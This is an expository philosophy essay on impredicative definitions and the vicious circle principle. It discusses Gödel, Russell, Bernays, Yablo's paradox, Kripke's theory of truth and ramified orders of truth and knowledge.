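Gödel was prepared to accept concepts that violate even the "involving" principle. To say that a thing falls under such a concept would be to make a claim about all concepts, including that one. He argued that this only prevents us from building the concept's meaning out of something simpler, which a realist does not suppose we do. In a later note on his own copy of the essay, he questioned part of this argument, the assumption that a statement about all properties contains those properties in its meaning, as a conjunction contains its parts.

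The comparison with physical bodies is controversial, and according to the introductory note, Gödel did little to explain what "existing independently" means. But his main point is conditional, so it does not depend on the comparison. Even someone who doubts that sets exist independently can agree that the "definable" principle needs some further premise about what sets are.

### What Gödel conceded

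Gödel accepted the ban on impredicative definitions for notions that we construct. Suppose a notion is only a symbol with a rule for rewriting sentences without it. If the rule refers to all notions, including the one it introduces, the rewritten sentence will contain the symbol again, and we can never eliminate it.

Chwistek had found a more serious problem. In 1933 he showed that simple type theory becomes contradictory if we add the axiom that different definitions always yield different notions. The axiom is reasonable if notions are our constructions. A simplified argument, which need not be Chwistek's own, shows how a contradiction can arise. For any property F that notions of individuals may have, define a notion N(F) as follows:

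x falls under N(F) if and only if x is an individual and every notion of individuals has F.

By the axiom, different properties F give different notions N(F). Now let D be the property that belongs to N(F) whenever N(F) lacks F, and to nothing else. D is also a property of notions, so there is a notion N(D), and:

N(D) has D if and only if N(D) lacks D.

Both definitions are impredicative, because N(F) is one of the notions that "every notion" covers, and D is one of the properties that F ranges over. Orders block the argument because N(F) has a higher order than the notions it generalizes over, so F cannot apply to it. Gödel's realism blocks it by rejecting the axiom, since two definitions may describe the same concept, just as two phrases may describe the same man. Both solutions work, and Gödel accepted that the paradoxes should have different solutions for constructed notions and for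 concepts.

### Jung's defence of Russell

Gödel's distinction makes Russell's position look confused, since Russell did not think that we create mathematical objects. Jung (1994), in *The Logic of Principia Mathematica*, argues that Russell was consistent. The American philosopher W. V. Quine had criticized the principle on much the same grounds as Gödel, with the example of "the most typical Yale man", whom we identify by statistics that include his own. Jung replies that propositional functions, as Russell conceived them, are not like Yale men. He derives the "definable" principle from the "presupposing" principle, which Gödel himself found plausible:

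- A propositional function has the same structure as the expression that defines it. If the expression contains a bound variable, so does the function.
- A variable presupposes everything in its range.
- If the range included the function, the function would therefore presuppose itself, which the "presupposing" principle forbids.

Jung's argument answers the charge of inconsistency well, because a function may exist independently of us and still depend on its own parts. But the defence does not extend to sets, because a set's members determine what it is, whatever formula we use to pick it out. The argument explains why Russell accepted the principle, but it gives mathematicians no reason to accept it, since classical analysis can make do with sets.

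The claim about variables is the weakest step. Jung takes it from the philosopher Warren Goldfarb, who offered it as speculation about Russell's views, and Jung admits that part of the reasoning needs further argument. A realist could also reject the assumption that nothing presupposes itself. Jung mentions set theories in which some sets are, in effect, members of themselves, and these theories are consistent if standard set theory is. Picard likewise argues that objects could depend on each other for their existence.

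### Existence or specification

In 1935 the Swiss logician Paul Bernays suggested a different reason for accepting impredicative definitions. As the philosopher Øystein Linnebo explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernays started from finite sets. To form a subset of a set with n members, we decide for each member whether to include it. Two options for each member give 2ⁿ subsets, and we know this without defining any of them. Bernays held that mathematicians think of infinite sets by analogy, as the results of infinitely many independent choices. These choices specify a set in principle, so the set does not depend on any definition we later give of it.

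Linnebo finds the same idea in Ramsey's examples and contrasts it with Gödel's. For Gödel, an impredicative definition is safe if its object *exists* independently of the definition. For Ramsey and Bernays, as Linnebo reads them, it is safe if we can *specify* the object independently of the totality, at least in principle. The tallest man passes both tests.

Independent existence and independent specification give different results as tests of whether an impredicative definition is acceptable when the definition is about fiction. Let Julia be the most beautiful character in the story of Cinderella. This definition generalizes over all the characters, including Julia, but it is clearly harmless, and it picks out Cinderella. We can accept it without believing that Cinderella exists. We can also specify her in other ways, for instance as the girl who loses her slipper. Ramsey's "p and q" is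 similar, because writing out a truth table does not commit anyone to realism about truth-functions. Linnebo concludes that independent specification is at least as plausible a test as independent existence, but that the question needs further investigation.

The Cinderella example shows that independent existence is not necessary, but it is less clear that Bernays's test justifies classical mathematics. If a specification has to be a finite description, the test is close to Russell's wording, which excludes only objects that have no other definition. The real numbers that Gödel mentioned would then fail the test. To admit them, Bernays has to count infinitely many choices as a specification, although nobody could make them all. This resembles Ramsey's appeal to infinitely long propositions, and someone who accepts only what finite beings can define has no reason to grant it.

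*Realism and the debate on impredicativity, 1917-1944* (2017) says that the acceptability of impredicative definitions has not caused major controversy in recent years. But philosophers who try to revive the derivation of mathematics from logic still have to face the question. In *Taking Stock*, Wright (2021) raises a doubt about whether impredicative definitions even make sense at crucial points in the derivation of arithmetic and analysis. This doubt does not depend on the paradoxes or on the view that we construct mathematical objects. Gödel's realism does not settle it, because an object can exist without our understanding the words meant to pick it out. Wright considers the objection extremely challenging, but sees a possible answer in Linnebo's more recent work.

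## Self-referring statements and circular arguments

Whitehead and Russell applied the vicious circle principle to arguments as well as definitions. In *The Theory of Logical Types* they call an argument a vicious-circle fallacy if it relies on a totality that the principle forbids, though its conclusion may still be true. Their first example starts from the law of excluded middle, in the form "all propositions are true or false". Since the law is itself a proposition, it seems to follow that the law is true or false.

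The law of excluded middle says that all propositions are true or false. Someone might argue that the law is itself true or false because it is a proposition, but this counts the law among the propositions it is about. Whitehead and Russell object that "all propositions" has no definite range until someone limits it, and that any limit leaves the law outside that range. For instance, "all propositions of order n are true or false" has order n + 1. It is still true or false, but this follows from the separate law for propositions of order n + 1.

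Their other example is a sceptic who claims to know nothing. An opponent asks whether he knows that he knows nothing. If he does, he knows something, so his claim is false. Whitehead and Russell think both are mistaken. The sceptic's claim is nonsense until he limits the propositions he has in mind, and the opponent's refutation works only if the claim is one of those propositions. If the sceptic says instead, "I know no proposition of order n," his claim has order n + 1, so he can know it without contradicting himself.

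The limit protects the sceptic but weakens his position. If he knows his claim, he knows something of order n + 1. He can deny all knowledge of that order too, but only in a claim of order n + 2. No single claim covers every order, so he cannot state the complete scepticism he began with.

In *The Theory of Types*, the American philosopher Paul Weiss complained that the principle rules out a familiar way of refuting general claims by applying them to themselves. He noted that Russell himself had used this method against the French philosopher Henri Bergson, whose formula for the comic was that we laugh at living things treated as machines. Russell objected that every formula treats living things mechanically, so by Bergson's own rule the formula was laughable. Weiss also pointed out that philosophers intend claims such as "all ideas are psychologically conditioned" to apply to themselves.

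Whitehead and Russell find the same fallacy in reasoning from their definition of identity, by which x is identical with y if y has every property of x. If x is identical with a and also with y, then "identical with a" is a property of x, so y is also identical with a. The conclusion is correct, but "identical with a" generalizes over all properties and so cannot be one of them. A longer argument avoids the fallacy by taking one property at a time. Let F be any property of y. If x lacked F, then "not F", which has the same order as F, would be a property of x and therefore of y. So x has F, and since a has every property of x, a has F too.

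### The liar and the orders of truth

Whitehead and Russell interpret "I am lying" as "There is a proposition that I am asserting and that is false." The variable hidden in "there is a proposition" must have a definite order, so the statement becomes:

L: I am asserting a false proposition of order n.

Suppose the speaker asserts only L. Since L generalizes over propositions of order n, it has order n + 1. The speaker is therefore asserting no proposition of order n, so L is false. Its falsehood does not make it true, because L is a falsehood of order n + 1 and is only about falsehoods of order n.

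This solution gives "true" and "false" a different meaning at each order. Whitehead and Russell begin with simple judgments such as "this is red", which is true if a corresponding fact exists. No single fact corresponds to "all men are mortal". It has what they call second-order truth if every judgment of the form "if x is a man, x is mortal" is true in the first sense, and second-order falsehood if at least one of those judgments is false in the first sense. They define each higher kind of truth using a lower kind, and no kind applies to every proposition.

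Whitehead and Russell show that the paradox does not return if "I am lying" is read as a whole series of statements, one for each order. "I am asserting a false proposition of order 1" is false, because nothing in the series has order 1. But that statement is itself a false proposition of order 2, so "I am asserting a false proposition of order 2" is true. That true statement is the only one of order 3, so "I am asserting a false proposition of order 3" is false. The rest of the series alternates between true and false in the same way.

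### Four kinds of circularity

The word "circular" covers several things that the vicious circle principle treats differently.

| Kind | Example | What the principle implies |
|---|---|---|
| A definition that uses its own term | "A lucky number is a number next to a lucky number" | Nothing directly, since the fault does not depend on a totality |
| A definition that generalizes over a range containing its object | The least upper bound of a set of reals, defined by reference to all reals | Forbidden if the object has no other definition |
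| A recursive definition | The factorial | Allowed, if the natural numbers are given |
| An argument that assumes its conclusion | "Trust Ann, because Bob vouches for her, and trust Bob, because Ann vouches for him" | Nothing |

The American logician Frederic Fitch distinguished the first two kinds in "Self-Reference in Philosophy" (1946), which Bartlett (1992) reprints in *Reflexivity*. Fitch thought it objectionable to define a thing in terms of itself. A definition of a real number that refers to all real numbers is circular only in a secondary sense, because it mentions a class to which the number belongs.

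The factorial of n, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Its recursive definition has two clauses:

- 0! = 1
- (n + 1)! = (n + 1) × n!

The factorial sign appears on both sides of the second clause, but each value depends only on the one before. To find 3! we need 2!, then 1!, then 0!, which the first clause supplies. The definition of a lucky number has no such starting point, because checking whether a number is next to a lucky number only leads to another number whose status is also undecided.

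A circle can return if we replace the two clauses with a single explicit definition. For example, we could define m as the factorial of n if the pair (n, m) belongs to every set that contains (0, 1) and contains (k + 1, (k + 1) × j) whenever it contains (k, j). This definition generalizes over all such sets, including the set of pairs that it defines. We can avoid the circle by instead defining m as the factorial of n if there is a finite list that starts with 1 and ends with m, in which we get each later entry by multiplying the one before it by 1, then 2, then 3 and so on up to n. Numbers can encode finite lists, so this version generalizes only over numbers.

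Circular arguments have a different fault. They assume their conclusions, so they give no independent reason to believe them. The case of Ann and Bob involves only two people and no illegitimate totality.

### Harmless self-reference

Gödel gave a simple example of a sentence that refers to a totality containing it: "Every sentence (of a given language) contains at least one relation word." The sentence applies to itself, and it meets its own condition because "contains" is a relation word.

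This example refutes a general ban on self-reference, but the vicious circle principle need not exclude it. A sentence in Gödel's sense is a string of words. Grammar determines which strings are sentences independently of what this one means, and we can identify the string by spelling it out. Whitehead and Russell restricted statements about all *propositions*, and the liar requires such a statement because its truth depends on its meaning.

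In 1931 Gödel showed that a sentence can refer to its own provability. He assigned a number to every formula and proof of a formal system, so that "this formula has a proof" became a statement about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is true if and only if G has no proof in the system. If the system proves only true sentences, it cannot prove G, because G would then be false. So G is true but unprovable. A sentence that is true if and only if it is not true produces a contradiction, but G does not. Gödel's theorem applies to the system of *Principia*, so types and orders do not prevent this kind of self-reference.

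Programmers also use self-reference. *In Praise of Impredicativity* (Bry, 2018) describes a program that checks whether programs follow certain rules and another that makes programs more efficient. Each can also be applied to itself. Types would forbid this if the programs were predicates that take themselves as arguments, and Bry develops a logic that allows such predicates.

### Can type theory state its own rules?

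Type theory seems to break its own rules when it is stated. Weiss presented the problem as a dilemma. If the theory is about all propositions, it refers to a totality that it rules out as illegitimate. If it is about only some, a further statement must specify which ones, and that statement is about the whole hierarchy. Fitch likewise argued that ramified type theory "could not even be stated", because a proposition about all propositions can have no order.

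Gödel's version concerns types, not orders. Simple type theory assumes that if one object can replace another in one meaningful proposition, it can do so in every meaningful proposition. This assumption has to cover objects of all types, but in type theory a variable can range over only one type, so the theory cannot express it.

Whitehead and Russell argue in their defence that words such as "true", "function" and "class" are systematically ambiguous. A sentence containing them has a separate meaning for each type or order, and the same reasoning can be valid for all these meanings. "Every proposition is true or false" then stands for a series of laws, one for each order.

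This ambiguity explains how Whitehead and Russell can state general laws of logic, but it has limits. They acknowledge that a statement about how many things exist can be true for one type and false for another. If there are n individuals, there are 2ⁿ classes of individuals, so "there are more than n things" is false of individuals but true of classes. Ambiguity also doesn't allow anyone to state the theory as a whole. "Every proposition has an order" becomes "every proposition of order 1 has an order", "every proposition of order 2 has an order" and so on, and none of these statements implies that the series covers all propositions.

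A better defence is that the rules are about symbols. Whitehead and Russell said in a footnote that having a meaning is a property of signs, so the restrictions on functions do not apply to a statement about whether a phrase has a meaning. Gödel agreed that his objection does not apply to this version. Fitch accepted the defence only for uninterpreted symbols. He argued that once the symbols have meanings, type theory must classify the meanings too, and it cannot assign a type to the meaning of "type".

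Wittgenstein had raised a related objection. As Davant recounts, he thought that rules for symbols should not mention what the symbols mean, and that Russell's did. Logicians can meet this demand by using a language outside the system to specify the permitted formulas by their shape. Type theory is then not self-refuting, but it is no longer a universal language that can express everything, including its own rules. This is a serious loss only if the theory is supposed to describe all propositions, rather than just serve as a system for doing mathematics.

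### Yablo's paradox

The American philosopher Stephen Yablo devised a paradox in which no sentence seems to refer to itself. It first appeared in a 1985 article, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, and became well known through Yablo (1993). Imagine an endless list of sentences:

- S₁: For every k greater than 1, Sₖ is untrue.
- S₂: For every k greater than 2, Sₖ is untrue.
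- S₃: For every k greater than 3, Sₖ is untrue.

The list continues in the same way. Suppose some sentence Sₙ is true. Then every later sentence is untrue, including Sₙ₊₁. But every sentence after Sₙ₊₁ is also untrue, which is what Sₙ₊₁ asserts, so Sₙ₊₁ is true. This contradiction means that no sentence on the list is true. But then every sentence after S₁ is untrue, so S₁ is true after all.

Yablo concluded that a paradox like the liar can be "not in any way circular". The British philosopher Graham Priest disagreed in 1997. We cannot write out infinitely many sentences, so we have to specify them by a general condition, and Priest argued that this condition refers to itself, because a number meets it if no greater number meets it. Yablo's defenders can answer that the circularity is in how we describe the list, and that each sentence still refers only to later ones.

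Landini distinguishes several forms of self-reference and describes Yablo's list as an attempt to avoid one of them, the "indexical" form found in the traditional liar ("this sentence is false"). Orders block the paradox whether or not the list is self-referring. Each sentence generalizes over all the later ones, so it must have a higher order than any of them. The orders would therefore have to keep falling forever, which is impossible because they are whole numbers no lower than 1.

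We could instead give "untrue" a fixed meaning, "not a true proposition of order n". Every sentence on the list then has order n + 1, so none is a true proposition of order n. They are therefore all true in the sense that applies to order n + 1, and there is no contradiction.

Orders therefore restrict statements more than the vicious circle principle requires. No sentence on Yablo's list belongs to the range it generalizes over, so the principle as usually stated does not exclude the list. Orders exclude it because they also require every chain of dependence to end.

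### Theories that allow self-reference

In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), Russell admitted that his theory had not persuaded other logicians, though he still thought it sound. One difficulty is that speakers often do not know which order they need. Saul Kripke's "Outline of a Theory of Truth" (1975) gives an example in which John Dean, a White House lawyer, says that everything President Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's statement, so each statement would need a higher order than the other.

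Yet both statements can have clear truth values. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, such as the date of the break-in, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's statement is true.

Kripke's theory generalizes this reasoning. It uses a single word "true" and begins with sentences that do not contain it, such as "snow is white". Once such a sentence is true, "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true. A claim that all of someone's statements are false becomes false as soon as one of them is true. We repeat the process, beyond every finite stage if necessary, until no further sentence gains a truth value. The liar sentence and the sentences on Yablo's list never gain one. The stage at which a sentence gains its value plays a role similar to an order, but it depends on the facts as well as the sentence's form.

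The drawback is that Kripke's language cannot fully describe its own results. The liar is not true, but the sentence "the liar is not true" has no truth value in the language, and Kripke conceded that asserting it requires a further language. Fitch had met a similar problem in the 1960s, in another paper that Bartlett reprints. Fitch's system could define truth for its own sentences because he gave up excluded middle. However, expressing which propositions lack a truth value required a second kind of "not", then a third, and so on. Fitch considered this an improvement, since one language could contain all of these negations.

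The revision theory, which the philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap set out in 1993, accepts even definitions that use their own term. Suppose we define a person as "chosen" in this way:

x is chosen if and only if x is Socrates, or x is Plato and Plato is not chosen.

We can start with any guess about who is chosen, use the definition to produce a new answer, and then apply the definition to each new answer in turn. After the first guess, Socrates is always chosen and Aristotle never is, while Plato alternates indefinitely between being chosen and not. The definition therefore settles every case except Plato's. Gupta and Belnap treat truth as a concept of this kind. Ordinary sentences reach a stable truth value whatever the first guess, while the liar sentence keeps alternating between true and false.

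### Why some logicians still use orders

Ramsey kept orders out of mathematics by assigning the liar and similar paradoxes to his Group B, the paradoxes that depend on ideas about language and thought. But Russell had found another paradox in 1903 that does not seem to belong in that group. For any class m of propositions, there is a proposition "every member of m is true", which may or may not belong to m. Let w be the class of all such propositions that do not belong to their own m, and let p be "every member of w is true". Then p belongs to w if and only if it does not.

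Hodes (2015) shows in *Why Ramify?* that this argument does not depend on the notion of truth, since "every member of m is true" can be rewritten as "for every proposition q, if q belongs to m, then q". The argument can therefore be stated in simple type theory. Assigning orders to propositions would block it, because p generalizes over the members of w and so must have a higher order than they do.

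Even so, Hodes does not think the paradox justifies orders. The paradox assumes that different classes m always yield different propositions. Hodes replaces the classes with propositional functions and argues that the assumption is then implausible on Russell's view, since Russell denied that a function is part of the propositions it yields. Salmon (2013), in *Russell's Law*, also finds that simple type theory can partly solve this paradox and others like it without orders.

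Hodes defends a different reason for orders, which applies to anyone who reads "for every φ" as a claim about expressions. On this reading, "for every φ, φ is true of Socrates" is true if every sentence we get by replacing φ with a suitable expression is true. Without orders, one suitable expression is "for every φ, φ is true of x". Putting "Socrates" for x gives back the sentence we started with, so its truth would depend on itself. With orders, every replacement has a lower order, so the series of replacements ends.

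Hodes finds evidence that Russell was inclined towards this view, which would explain how he could generalize over propositions while denying that they are real things. But a strong version of the view requires infinitely long propositions, and Russell thought we can understand only finite ones.

Orders also have a use in the theory of knowledge. In 1963, Fitch published an argument that if every truth *can* be known, every truth *is* known. Suppose p is true but nobody knows it. Then "p is true and nobody knows p" is also true. Anyone who knew this second truth would know p, but it would also be true that nobody knows p, which is a contradiction. So if some truth is unknown, there is a truth that nobody can know.

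In *Russellian typing knowledge and Fitch's paradox of knowability*, Raclavský blocks Fitch's argument by assigning orders to knowledge, and justifies these orders with the vicious circle principle. If p has order 1, "nobody has first-order knowledge of p" has a higher order, so knowing it takes second-order knowledge. Someone could then, without contradiction, have second-order knowledge of p when nobody has first-order knowledge of it. It is hard to explain how a person could know p in one sense and not in the other, when p is the same in both cases.
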